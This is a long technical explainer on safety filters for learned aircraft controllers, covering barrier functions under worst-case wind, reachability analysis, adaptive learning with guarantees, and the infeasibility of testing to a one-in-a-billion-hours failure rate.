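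The condition also helps if something outside the model pushes the aircraft through the floor. At z = −10 metres, it requires a climb of at least 1 m/s, which brings the aircraft back. Ames and colleagues consider this an important practical advantage, since noise and modelling errors can push a real system out of its safe set. They also allow αh to be replaced with any increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0. The method then loses little generality because, under mild assumptions, if some controller can keep a closed and bounded safe set invariant, the set's h satisfies a condition of this kind.

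### Adding the wind

Now suppose that the vertical wind satisfies |d| ≤ D, where D is a number, here 5 m/s. Since dz/dt = u + d, the worst wind is a steady downdraught of strength D, and the condition has to hold even then:

u − D ≥ −αz

With α = 0.1 per second, this becomes

u ≥ −0.1z + 5

At 100 metres the aircraft may command a descent of 5 m/s. At 50 metres it must stop commanding descent, and at the floor it must command a climb of 5 m/s, which exactly cancels the worst downdraught.

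The drawback of the guarantee is the 50-metre margin, D/α. In calm air, a controller that keeps commanding a descent will bring the aircraft towards 50 metres but no lower. In a steady updraught of 5 m/s, the aircraft will approach 100 metres, because the rule still allows for a downdraught. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) likewise finds that conservatism is worst when real disturbances are much milder than assumed. Measuring or learning the wind in flight can justify a smaller D, as a later section explains.

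A larger α reduces the margin but makes the intervention more abrupt. With α = 0.1, an aircraft 100 metres above the floor may sink at 10 m/s in the worst wind, and its climb command must then increase by 1 m/s every second, an acceleration of about 0.1 g. With α = 1, the margin is only 5 metres, but the aircraft may sink at 10 m/s when it is 10 metres above the floor, and stopping the descent takes about 1 g.

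A designer could also leave D out of the rule and accept a set somewhat larger than the safe one, as in the Segway work. Freire and colleagues note that this approach, called input-to-state safety, is generally less conservative, but the violations it allows may be unacceptable in safety-critical applications. For this simple model, raising the software's floor by 50 metres gives exactly the worst-case rule.

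For a general system, the designer subtracts the largest fall in h that the disturbance can cause. *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Wang and Xu, 2022) gives this fall as the disturbance limit times the sensitivity of h to the disturbance. The rule then covers every wind within that limit with one inequality.

*Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function* (2025) adds a term that grows without limit as h approaches zero, so the rule can be written without knowing D. For the aircraft, such a rule could be u ≥ −0.1z + 5/z. It would stop the descent about one metre above the floor in a 5 m/s downdraught, and about half a metre above it in a 10 m/s downdraught. But the aircraft must climb at 10 m/s to offset a 10 m/s downdraught, so the team still needs to know D to check that the aircraft can climb fast enough.

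### The safety filter

A safety filter applies the rule to a learned controller's commands. At each step it takes the learned command u_L and looks for the closest command that satisfies the barrier condition:

minimise (u − u_L)² subject to u ≥ −0.1z + 5

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. Here the solution is the larger of u_L and −0.1z + 5. If the learned controller commands a descent of 4 m/s at 200 metres, the filter passes the command unchanged, but at 60 metres it reduces the descent to 1 m/s. The proof doesn't depend on where u_L comes from, so the guarantee is the same for a well-trained neural network, a badly trained one, and one that is still learning.

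With several commands, the barrier condition has the form a·u ≥ b, where a lists how strongly each command raises h and b collects everything else. If the commands have no limits, the closest safe command is

u = u_L + max(0, b − a·u_L) a / (a·a)

Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) use such a filter in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*. Their simulated aircraft takes commands for forward acceleration, roll rate and pitch rate. The objective includes weights because changes in acceleration and roll rate have different units and sizes.

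Lavretsky, a Boeing flight-control engineer, uses barrier functions in *Control of Flight* (2026) to keep aircraft within operating limits, but warns that they are not "safe" in themselves. Near a limit, the barrier cancels the ordinary controller and becomes part of the feedback loop. The loop therefore still needs stability margins, which measure how much more strongly or how much later the real aircraft can respond than the model predicts before the loop becomes unstable. For linear models the barrier has a closed-form solution, so engineers can calculate these margins with their usual methods, and the aircraft does not have to solve an optimisation problem in flight.

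### The largest set that a controller can keep safe

The function h = z works in this example only because the model lets the aircraft change its climb rate instantly. To add inertia, let v be the climb rate through the air, and let the controller choose the vertical acceleration u, up to 4 m/s² in either direction:

dz/dt = v + d

dv/dt = u

An aircraft diving at 25 m/s in a 5 m/s downdraught sinks at 30 m/s. Even at full acceleration it needs 7.5 seconds and 112.5 metres to stop sinking, so at 100 metres it is already lost if the downdraught continues. In general, the aircraft can stay above the floor in every permitted wind only if

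z ≥ (5 − v)²/8

when v is below 5 m/s, and z ≥ 0 otherwise.

Most aircraft models have no such formula. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability calculates the set numerically, as the outcome of a game between the controller and the disturbance. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, let the disturbance react instantly to the controller's choice, so that the result covers the worst case.

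The calculation gives each state x a value V(x), the lowest h that will occur if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbance as badly as possible. It starts with V = h on a grid of states and works backwards in time. In each round, a computer updates every grid point:

V_new(x) = min( h(x), max over u of min over d of V(next state) )

For each command, the calculation finds the wind that leads to the worst next state. It then picks the command with the best worst case and sets V to the lower of that value and the current h. Each round extends V one time step further into the future, and states with too little room to recover gradually drop out of the set V ≥ 0. When V stops changing, the remaining set is the largest that any controller can keep safe, up to the error of the grid. The calculation also gives the command to use at the edge of this set.

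*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) calls this the ideal set for a safety filter, since no filter can enforce a larger one under the same assumptions. In the example with inertia, it includes level flight 3.1 metres above the floor. Most of the barrier rule's 50-metre margin therefore results from intervening gently. A filter based on the largest set can wait until the last moment, but then it has to pull up at full acceleration. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes a compromise that uses V as a barrier function and lets it fall gradually towards zero.

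The drawback of reachability is the size of the grid. A grid with 100 points per state variable has 10,000 points for two variables, a million for three, and 10¹⁶ for the eight variables of the F-16 model. Storing one four-byte number for each point in the F-16 grid would take 40 million gigabytes.

Faster hardware has helped, but only for small models. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, use one graphics processor to solve a three-variable problem in 9 milliseconds and a four-variable problem, with 31 points per variable, in 16 milliseconds. Such calculations used to take minutes to hours, so engineers did them before operation, but a robot with a simple model can now recalculate its safe set while moving. An eight-variable grid with 31 points per variable would have about 850 billion points, and one solution would take about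 four hours even if the time per point stayed the same. This spacing is also coarse, with one point every 100 metres over an altitude range of 3,000 metres.

One way around this is to split the model into smaller parts. Bansal and colleagues describe exact results of this kind for quadrotor models with six and ten variables. If the parts influence each other too strongly, engineers can treat that influence as an extra disturbance, which keeps the guarantee but makes the safe set smaller. Neural networks can handle much larger problems. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) trained networks to approximate V for problems with up to 80 variables. But a network may give a positive value to a state from which the aircraft cannot recover, so its output isn't a worst-case guarantee unless someone also proves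 a limit on its error.

### Predictive filters

*Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) lists predictive control as a third approach to safety filters, alongside barrier functions and reachability. A predictive filter searches for a short plan that starts with a command close to the learned one, stays safe in every permitted wind, and ends in a set of states from which a simple controller is known to keep the system safe. For the aircraft, the final set could be all states at least 50 metres above the floor with a climb rate of at least 5 m/s. If the filter finds a plan, it issues the first command and plans again at the next step. Otherwise, it continues with the previous plan, which still leads to the final set.

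The filter avoids a grid over all states because it plans only from the aircraft's current state. But it has to solve a larger optimisation problem at every step than a barrier filter does, and the designer still has to find the final set. Weekly and Bayen suggest calculating that set by reachability.

### Limited control authority

The barrier rule fails if it requires more than the aircraft can do. Suppose the aircraft in the model without inertia can climb at only 3 m/s. Below 20 metres, the rule requires a faster climb, so the quadratic program has no solution. The software could limit the command to 3 m/s or allow the barrier condition to be violated at a penalty, but Molnar and colleagues point out that both options lose the formal guarantee. As noted earlier, no controller can guarantee the floor at that climb rate, so the team needs either a higher climb rate or good reasons for using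 a smaller D.

More often the aircraft has enough authority but needs time and space to use it. The standard repair is to work with a smaller safe set based on a backup manoeuvre, as on the F-16. Ames and colleagues define h at each state as the lowest safety margin that would occur if the manoeuvre started there. For a pull-up at 2 m/s² in the worst wind, this gives

h = z − (5 − v)²/4

for v below 5 m/s. An aircraft diving at 25 m/s must then start its recovery by 225 metres, compared with 112.5 metres for the strongest possible pull-up. In return, the quadratic program always has a solution, because the pull-up itself is an available command that satisfies the condition. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) finds a smaller set in a different way, by intersecting the original one with further sets until the available commands are sufficient.

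### Constraints that respond late

In the model with inertia, the condition dz/dt ≥ −0.1z contains v and d but not the command u. At any given moment it either holds or doesn't, and the controller can't change that immediately. The usual repair is a high-order barrier, which turns the condition into a second barrier function:

h₂ = v + 0.1z − 5

As long as h₂ ≥ 0, the height obeys the original rule in every permitted wind. Applying the barrier condition to h₂, again with α = 0.1 and the worst wind, gives a rule that does contain the command:

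u ≥ −0.2v − 0.01z + 1

If h and h₂ both start non-negative, they stay non-negative. But the rule now allows for the wind twice, so in calm air the aircraft levels off at 100 metres instead of 50.

The high-order barrier can also require more acceleration than the limit allows. At 500 metres and v = −45 m/s, it requires 5 m/s², but the limit is 4 m/s². The program therefore has no solution, even though the aircraft could recover within 312.5 metres. In *A Comprehensive Review on Control Barrier Functions*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025) write that a common cause of such failures is deriving barriers from the shape of the safe set without checking them against the dynamics.

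Some aircraft commands also act later than others. In the model of Molnar and colleagues, acceleration and pitch rate appear in the second derivative of position, while roll rate appears only in the third. A barrier that stops at the second derivative therefore never uses roll. Molnar and colleagues build the barrier in stages, a method called backstepping, so that the aircraft can accelerate, pitch and roll to avoid a collision.

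### Several constraints at once

Two rules that work separately can contradict each other. Suppose the aircraft without inertia must also stay below a ceiling H metres above the floor. With the same α and D, the rules are

u ≥ −0.1z + 5

u ≤ 0.1(H − z) − 5

Both can hold only if H is at least 100 metres, twice the margin D/α. In an 80-metre corridor, an aircraft halfway up would have to command a climb and a descent of at least 1 m/s each at the same time.

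The contradiction comes from the choice of α, not the wind, since the aircraft could climb at the floor and descend at the ceiling. With α = 0.2, a corridor of 50 metres is enough. Another repair is to combine all the constraints in one barrier function, as Molnar and colleagues do for other aircraft and several geofences (boundaries in the air that the aircraft may not cross). The designer must then check that, at every state, some available command satisfies the combined condition. Reachability handles several constraints directly by starting from the lowest of their h values, but it still requires its usual heavy computation.

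### Computation at discrete instants

The proof assumes that the barrier condition holds at every moment, but a computer updates the command only at intervals. If the computer holds the command for Δ seconds, an aircraft without inertia that descends as fast as the rule allows in the worst wind goes from height z above the floor to z(1 − 0.1Δ). This is safe for intervals up to 10 seconds, but with an interval of 20 seconds, an aircraft that starts 100 metres above the floor ends up 100 metres below it.

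The standard repair is to write the condition for time steps from the beginning:

h(next step) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now), with γ between 0 and 1

*Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) uses a condition of this type that holds for every disturbance within a bound. It keeps the system safe at the update times, but h could still fall below zero between them, so the designer has to add a margin for the largest possible change in h within one step.

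This margin matters most for a filter that waits until the edge of the largest safe set. Suppose the filter runs ten times a second and the aircraft with inertia is diving at 25 m/s in the worst downdraught. Before the next update, the learned controller may push the aircraft down at full acceleration. The aircraft would then lose 3 metres of height and, because it is diving faster, need an extra 3 metres to recover. The filter must therefore intervene 6 metres before the edge, or 0.6 metres if it runs a hundred times a second.

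## Can a controller learn in operation and keep a worst-case guarantee?

A controller can keep a worst-case guarantee while it learns, provided that it rules out only winds that its measurements have contradicted. In the previous section, the barrier rule kept the aircraft 50 metres above its floor in calm air because it had to allow for a downdraught that never came. Measurements in flight can show that so strong a downdraught is impossible, which lets the controller use a smaller margin. A learning algorithm can also stay safe by choosing only among policies already proved safe, as a later section explains. Regulators are cautious about learning in service, so a mathematical guarantee would not by itself get such a controller certified.

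### Ruling out winds

Set-membership learning keeps every model that is consistent with the measurements so far and guards against the worst of them. For the aircraft, split the vertical wind into two parts:

d = θ + w

Here θ is a wind that stays constant during the flight, and w is the gusts. The team knows that θ lies between −5 and 5 m/s and that gusts never exceed 1 m/s in either direction. Together they can reach 6 m/s, so with α = 0.1 per second the barrier rule starts with a margin of 60 metres.

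The aircraft measures d by subtracting the commanded climb rate from the actual one. Suppose the first measurement is −2 m/s. A gust can shift the measurement by at most 1 m/s in either direction, so θ lies between −3 and −1 m/s. The strongest downdraught still possible is 4 m/s, and the margin falls to 40 metres. A second measurement of −1 m/s puts θ between −2 and 0 m/s. Only values from −2 to −1 m/s fit both measurements, so the strongest possible downdraught is now 3 m/s and the margin is 30 metres.

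The aircraft is safe throughout. At every moment the rule is u ≥ −0.1z + D, where D is the strongest downdraught that the measurements still allow. The real downdraught never exceeds D, so

dz/dt = u + d ≥ −0.1z

This same inequality kept the aircraft above the floor when D was fixed. A measurement can lower D but never raise it, so the rule still allows every command it allowed before. The guarantee holds without an exact value of θ, as long as the controller never excludes the true value.

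How far the margin can fall depends on the gusts. If θ is really −1.5 m/s, the smallest possible margin is 25 metres, and the aircraft gets close to it only after measuring an upward gust of nearly 1 m/s. If no upward gust exceeds 0.5 m/s, the margin never falls below 30 metres. Averaging many measurements would soon give an estimate close to −1.5, but only if the gusts average out to zero, a condition the worst-case argument does not rely on.

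Sensor errors widen the interval too. If the measured climb rate can be wrong by 0.5 m/s, each measurement determines θ only to within 1.5 m/s. One remedy is to compare heights over a longer period. With heights accurate to 1 metre, the average wind over 10 seconds is accurate to 0.2 m/s. Cohen, Belta and Tron (2022) use an integral method of this kind in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty*. Their method also covers uncertainty about how strongly the commands act, and they demonstrate it on two numerical examples.

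If θ drifts, old measurements go out of date and the interval must widen again. Suppose θ can change by up to 0.01 m/s every second. After 100 seconds without a new measurement, the interval of −2 to −1 has grown to −3 to 0, and the margin is back to 40 metres. A controller that ignored the drift would still guard only against downdraughts of up to 3 m/s, so in one of 4 m/s it could sink through the floor at 1 m/s.

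The widening does no harm by itself in this model, because the aircraft can change its climb rate instantly. It can do harm if the aircraft has inertia. An aircraft diving at 25 m/s then needs 98 metres to recover if the downdraught can reach 3 m/s, and 105 metres if it can reach 4 m/s. If the limit rose suddenly from 3 to 4 m/s while the aircraft was diving at 100 metres, it could have too little room to recover. The filter therefore has to allow for future drift when it decides how low the aircraft may dive.

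Measurements can also contradict the assumptions. A third reading of +3 m/s would put θ between 2 and 4, which doesn't overlap with the earlier interval. Either θ has changed, or a gust or a sensor error has exceeded its limit. The controller can then detect that its guarantee no longer holds, but the guarantee may have failed some time earlier.

### Adaptive barrier functions

Adaptive control, an older field, keeps a single estimate θ̂ and adjusts it continuously. Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, combined this idea with barrier functions. They consider systems of the form

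dx/dt = f(x) + F(x)θ + g(x)u

where F is known and θ is a list of unknown constants. There are no gusts. If the safe set does not depend on θ, the controller must choose u so that

(∂h/∂x) ( f + Fθ̂ + gu ) ≥ 0

In other words, h must not fall if the estimate is right. The estimate changes according to

dθ̂/dt = −Γ ( (∂h/∂x) F )ᵀ

where Γ, the adaptation gain, is a matrix that sets how fast it changes. For the aircraft, the two formulas reduce to u ≥ −θ̂ and dθ̂/dt = −γ. The estimate therefore becomes more pessimistic at a constant rate, whatever the wind is doing.

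This looks too crude to guarantee anything, but the proof is short. It uses a function that combines the height with the error of the estimate:

H = z − (θ − θ̂)²/(2γ)

The rule keeps dH/dt = u + θ̂ from being negative. If H starts at zero or above, it therefore stays there, and z never falls below (θ − θ̂)²/(2γ). To ensure that H starts at zero or above, the designer needs a gain of at least c²/(2z(0)), where c is the largest possible initial error.

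Suppose the aircraft starts at 100 metres with θ̂ = 0. Then c = 5 m/s, and a gain of 0.125 m/s per second is enough. If the steady wind is −5 m/s and the aircraft always descends as fast as the rule allows, it sinks at 5 m/s at first. The estimate reaches −5 m/s after 40 seconds, and the descent stops exactly at the floor.

After that, the estimate keeps falling and the aircraft climbs faster and faster, which is safe but useless. The theorem doesn't require the estimate to converge to θ, or even to stay bounded. To make the method practical, Taylor and Ames choose a barrier function that is constant away from the edge of the safe set, so that the estimate changes, and the rule restricts the controller, only near the edge. In a cruise-control simulation, a car stayed at least the required 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle in front, even though its initial estimates of three friction parameters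 were ten times too high.

The usual condition dh/dt ≥ −αh would let the aircraft descend more freely, but it does not guarantee safety here. Taylor and Ames give a counterexample, dx/dt = θ + u with the safe set |x| ≤ 1, which is essentially the aircraft between a floor and a ceiling. With a controller that obeys this condition, the state and the estimation error settle into a cycle that repeatedly takes x outside the safe set. A condition based on H would be safe, but the controller cannot calculate H without knowing θ.

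### The robust adaptive version

Lopez, Slotine and How (2020), in *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, solve this problem by replacing the unknown error with its largest possible value, ϑ. Their condition for the aircraft is

u + θ̂ ≥ −α ( z − ϑ²/(2γ) )

and the update law is the same. The true error is at most ϑ, so the condition ensures dH/dt ≥ −αH. As before, H stays non-negative, the aircraft stays above the floor, and the estimate need not converge. The aircraft can now descend towards the floor, and an addition to the update law keeps θ̂ within the range of possible values.

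The theorem also states that the aircraft never leaves the smaller set z ≥ ϑ²/(2γ), but the example contradicts this. With γ = 1, α = 0.1 and ϑ = 10, the smaller set begins at 50 metres. If an aircraft starts there with θ̂ = 0 in a steady wind of −5 m/s and descends as fast as the rule allows, it drops to about 41 metres. The argument with H establishes only that the aircraft stays above the real floor, which is enough for safety.

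Lopez and colleagues combine this method with set-membership learning. They show that the system remains safe as measurements reduce ϑ, because the smaller ϑ relaxes the condition but is still at least as large as the true error. Moving the estimate into the narrower interval also brings it closer to θ, which can only raise H. The proof requires θ to be constant, and Lopez and colleagues leave external disturbances to future work. In the running example, adding the gust limit of 1 m/s to the rule covers them.

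For this aircraft, the adaptive estimate brings no benefit. The update law pushes θ̂ to the most pessimistic value allowed, which is initially −5 m/s. With γ = 1 and the gust allowance, the initial margin is 110 metres, compared with 60 metres for plain set-membership learning. After the two measurements, it is 30.5 metres, compared with 30. A higher gain reduces the difference, but Lopez and colleagues warn that very fast adaptation has well-known undesirable effects.

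Their simulations also show that measurements matter more than adaptation. A simulated aircraft had to fly a half loop without exceeding a pitch rate of 50 degrees per second, with two aerodynamic parameters known only within wide ranges. Without set-membership learning, which uses measurements to narrow those ranges, the adaptive and robust adaptive barriers were about equally conservative, and the adaptive one also made the control input chatter. With it, the ranges shrank by 63% and 90.5%, and the aircraft used 97.9% of the permitted pitch rate.

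In a second manoeuvre, where the aircraft pitched gently up and down, the same ranges shrank by only 16.5% and 77.3%, because the motion provided too little information about one of the parameters. This is a general limitation of learning in operation, since a cautious controller may never collect the data needed to justify flying less cautiously.

In *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)*, Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025) try to avoid this dependence on informative data. Their method runs a simulated reference aircraft alongside the real one and makes the real one follow it. If the two are 8 metres apart, the simulated aircraft must stay more than about 8 metres above the floor, so the real one cannot be below the floor. The distance between them shrinks to almost nothing even if the parameter estimates never become correct, and the margin shrinks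 with it. The proof covers linear systems with constant unknown parameters that act through the same channels as the commands, and does not include gusts. For the simpler of their two controllers, the safe set must also be large compared with the initial uncertainty.

Most of these formulas assume that commands affect h directly. *High Order Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2022) extends the robust adaptive method to constraints that commands affect only indirectly, such as a minimum height when the controller commands acceleration.

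### When the wind depends on height

So far the unknown part of the wind has been a single number. If it is an unknown function of height, the controller has to keep a set of possible functions instead of an interval. The deterministic kernel bound of Gutierrez and Hoagg, given earlier, gives such a set. It assumes that the norm of the wind profile f is at most b and that no measurement is wrong by more than ρ.

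The profile's squared norm is at most b², and each of the p measurement errors, divided by ρ and squared, is at most 1, so these terms add up to at most b² + p. For any profile that fits the measured winds y, they add up to at least yᵀ(K + ρ²I)⁻¹y. The prediction error at height x is at most σ(x) times the square root of the difference between these two limits.

With b = 4, the wind at any height could be up to 4 m/s in either direction before any measurement. The earlier measurement of −3 m/s at 100 metres, with ρ² = 0.1, uses 8.2 of a budget of 17. The wind at 100 metres must now lie between −3.6 and −1.8 m/s. At 200 metres the prediction is still zero, but the limit has fallen from 4 to 3 m/s because less of the budget remains.

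Probabilistic kernel bounds depend on b too, but they make a different assumption about the noise. The bound that Castañeda uses requires noise that is limited in size and also averages to zero. The deterministic bound requires only the limit, so it holds even for a sensor that always reads 0.3 m/s too low. (Gutierrez and Hoagg also describe the noise as Gaussian, but Gaussian noise has no hard limit, so the bound cannot apply to it literally.)

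The drawback is that repeated measurements do not average the noise away. After a thousand almost perfect measurements at one height, the error band still extends about ρ above and below the prediction, because a constant sensor error of that size would explain the data equally well.

Gutierrez and Hoagg use the bound online by subtracting the largest possible effect of the model error from the barrier condition. A kernel model normally becomes slower as data accumulate, so their algorithm keeps a fixed number of measurements, p. Some describe the wind near the current state and the others cover the rest of the range. When a new measurement arrives, the algorithm usually deletes one that largely duplicates others. Deleting correct measurements makes the model less accurate, but the bound remains valid. A recursive formula reduces the work per update from about p³ steps to p², or from a million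 to ten thousand for 100 measurements. Gutierrez and Hoagg report that the method satisfied the constraints for a pendulum and a mobile robot.

### Online learning with a probabilistic guarantee

All these guarantees require a hard limit on something the team may not know, such as the gust strength or the norm of the wind profile. Other online methods estimate the error statistically, so their guarantees hold only with a stated probability.

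Fisac and colleagues compute their safe set from disturbance bounds given by a Gaussian process, and recompute it as data arrive. Their controller overrides the learning algorithm at the edge of the set, and also when recent measurements suggest the bounds may be wrong. This second trigger assumes that the disturbance and its bound both change gradually with the state. Suppose the true wind is 2 m/s inside the bound, the wind and the bound can each change by at most 0.1 m/s per metre, and the aircraft moves at no more than 10 m/s. The bound then remains correct for at least one second, which gives the controller some time to react.

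They tested the method on a small quadrotor that learned by trial and error to follow a vertical path close to the ground. Although the safety analysis treated the quadrotor as a point mass, the quadrotor learned a suitable controller without crashing. The researchers then switched on a fan, creating a disturbance it had never experienced. With the online check, the quadrotor retreated from the region where its model had become unreliable. Without the check, such a disturbance could drive it into the ground even under a robust safety policy. The experiment is good evidence for monitoring the assumptions in flight, but the original bounds did not cover the fan's disturbance, so they did not guarantee the retreat.

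Castañeda's method deals with uncertainty about the effects of the commands themselves. If a unit of climb command might change the climb rate by anything from −0.2 to 1.5 m/s, no command is certain to raise the aircraft, and a larger one only increases the uncertainty. A safety filter based on this model would have no solution when the aircraft needed to climb. The method therefore keeps the uncertainty about at least one safe command direction low enough for the filter to have a solution. When that uncertainty reaches a critical level, the controller issues a command in that direction and measures the response, as a car would test its brakes while still far from the vehicle in front.

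The result guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the system stays in the safe set for as long as it runs, from every starting state in that set. This is much stronger than a guarantee for each moment. The result assumes that h is a valid barrier function for the real system, and its error bound is very wide. With 99 measurements, δ = 0.05 and an information gain of 5, the multiplier on the standard deviation is about 810, compared with 4.1 for the form given earlier. The evidence so far comes from simulated cruise control.

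*Neural Barriers* builds on *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2025), in which a small drone used a neural network to learn the effect of wind while flying. The drone stayed further from an obstacle after flying through the wind once, but the controller had no bound on the network's error and therefore no safety guarantee. The 2026 version uses conformal prediction to add an error band, based on new measurements that the network has not trained on, and requires the barrier condition to hold for the worst disturbance within that band.

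There are two ways to calculate the band. One estimates the disturbance from differences between successive states, and its validity depends on the accuracy of that estimate. The other is proven valid, but the proof requires limits on how quickly the true disturbance and the trajectory can change. In a simulation where the disturbance kept changing direction, neither version hit the obstacle. The system stayed 0.36 metres from it on average with the estimated band and 2.6 metres with the proven one, which was further than the 1.6 metres kept by a robust barrier that did not learn. With a tuned robust adaptive barrier, the system was inside the obstacle 42.5% of the time, but that barrier's guarantee did not apply because it assumes a constant θ.

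The hardware tests used the approximate band, set to contain the true disturbance with 90% probability. Three fans blew at a drone flying a figure-eight past two obstacles. With the versions that learned only in flight, the drone spent 0.38% and 1.43% of the time closer to the obstacles than allowed (about half a second and two seconds of a 150-second flight), depending on how much data they collected first. With a non-learning robust barrier, the drone violated the limit 0.06% of the time but stayed further away on average. With robust adaptive barriers, it violated the limit about 53% of the time.

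These results show a large improvement over the adaptive barriers, but they do not support the abstract's claim that the method "guarantees safety at all time". The 90% applies to the error band at a single moment, so it does not limit the probability of a violation at some point during a flight.

Some methods learn both before and during operation. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Kim, Kee and Panagou, 2025) trains several neural networks offline to predict how safe and efficient a given value of α would be. In operation, the controller tries candidate values on the networks and applies probabilistic checks, rejecting values for which the networks' predictions differ too much or show too much risk. It then uses the best of the rest. For the aircraft, this would mean a smaller margin where the networks predict that a late intervention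 would be safe. In simulations, the method was less conservative than barriers with a fixed α and kept collision rates low.

The table gives one example of each combination of learning and guarantee.

| | Probabilistic guarantee | Worst-case guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Offline learning | PAC-Bayes control: training on 1,000 simulated environments gives a limit on the collision rate in new ones | Wind measured every 10 metres before the flight, with a known limit on how fast it changes with height |
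| Online learning | Pan and colleagues: a neural network learns the disturbance in flight, with an error band from recent data | Lopez and colleagues: measurements rule out parameter values, and the barrier guards against the remaining error |

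## Can test data show a failure rate of one in a billion hours?

No feasible amount of failure-free testing can show on its own that a controller fails less often than once in a billion hours. A modest test can support such a claim only if engineers already have good reason to believe that the design contains no faults, and such a reason is hard to find for a learned controller.

### Where the figure comes from

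The certification rules, covered in the next section, require a catastrophic failure condition to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operational life of an aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) derive a failure rate from this requirement in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. All the aircraft of a modern type together make about 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights, which average about 90 minutes each. That is 150 million to 1.5 billion hours, so the failure rate has to be around 10⁻⁹ per hour.

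The figure is only an order of magnitude. At exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour, an aircraft type has a 14% chance of at least one such failure in 150 million flight hours, and a 78% chance in 1.5 billion. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) puts the chance at about 10% for 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and calls the requirement reasonable because an aircraft is likely to have many such systems.

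### The length of the test

Suppose failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT), the hourly version of the earlier (1 − ε)^N. Setting it equal to 1 − C gives the shortest failure-free test that shows a rate below λ with confidence C:

T = −ln(1 − C)/λ

Showing a failure rate of at most λ = 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence takes 3.0 billion failure-free hours, and 99% confidence takes 4.6 billion. If one failure occurs and the team leaves the system unchanged, 95% confidence takes 4.7 billion hours in total. If the team repairs the fault, the hours before the repair are data about a different system.

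Three billion hours is more than 340,000 years. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly about 100 million hours in its 30 years, so the test would require the entire working lives of 30 such fleets. Even the most heavily used aircraft types in Bloomfield and Rushby's estimate would retire halfway through the test.

Learning experiments are far smaller still. The 299 two-hour flights in the earlier example total only 598 hours. The 20 hardware trials of the obstacle-avoiding drone by Majumdar and colleagues lasted 100 seconds in total, or 5 seconds each on average. Reaching 3.0 billion hours would take about two trillion flights of that average length.

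Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test result. If the assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, then after t₀ failure-free hours the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand. To show that it has an even chance of running for a billion hours, a team would have to test it for a billion hours without a failure.

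A stronger prior belief shortens the required test, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief rather than on the test data. In one of their examples, the system must have a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, and the team tests it for only a thousand. To conclude that the system meets the requirement, the assessor must have put that chance at about 46% before the test began.

### Removing faults one by one

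*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines several ways to shorten the test. One is to repair faults as testing reveals them, fit a curve to the improvement, and extrapolate. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. Flight-control software that handles ten inputs a second and may fail in at most one in a billion ten-hour flights needs a failure probability below 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. According to the fitted curve, the program would reach that level after 23 repairs, but the last of those faults would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

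Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because the faults that cause frequent failures are found first, so each remaining fault takes longer to find and removing it helps less. One command and control system had been tested for 22 times its mean time to failure after 40 failures, and for 70 times after 130. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to rule that out except another long test.

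### Redundant copies

Engineers make hardware reliable by installing several units and taking a majority vote of their outputs. This works because physical faults, such as a worn component, occur more or less independently in different units. Software doesn't wear out, but a design fault is in every copy from the start, so identical copies that receive the same input make the same mistake. If three flight computers run the same frozen neural network and it commands too weak a climb in a strong downdraught, all three outputs agree and the vote accepts the wrong command.

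Separate teams could instead each write their own version of the software. Butler and Finelli calculate that if three versions each fail once in a million executions, and fail independently, at least two would fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution per second, that is a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

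Experiments contradict the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite one by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than there would be if failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are difficult, and each version fails on a random tenth of those and on no others. Each version then fails on one input in a thousand. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million, but in this example they do so on one in ten thousand. Neural networks trained on the same calm-weather recordings would probably share difficult inputs too.

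Testing can't show that versions fail independently to the degree that aviation needs. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both would fail together at a rate of around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, a hundred-year test would still most likely show no joint failure.

### Simulated hours

Computers can now simulate the required hours. Ten thousand processors, each simulating flight a thousand times faster than real time, would complete 3.0 billion hours in under two weeks. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the simulated conditions are realistic and whether the software that judges each run is correct.

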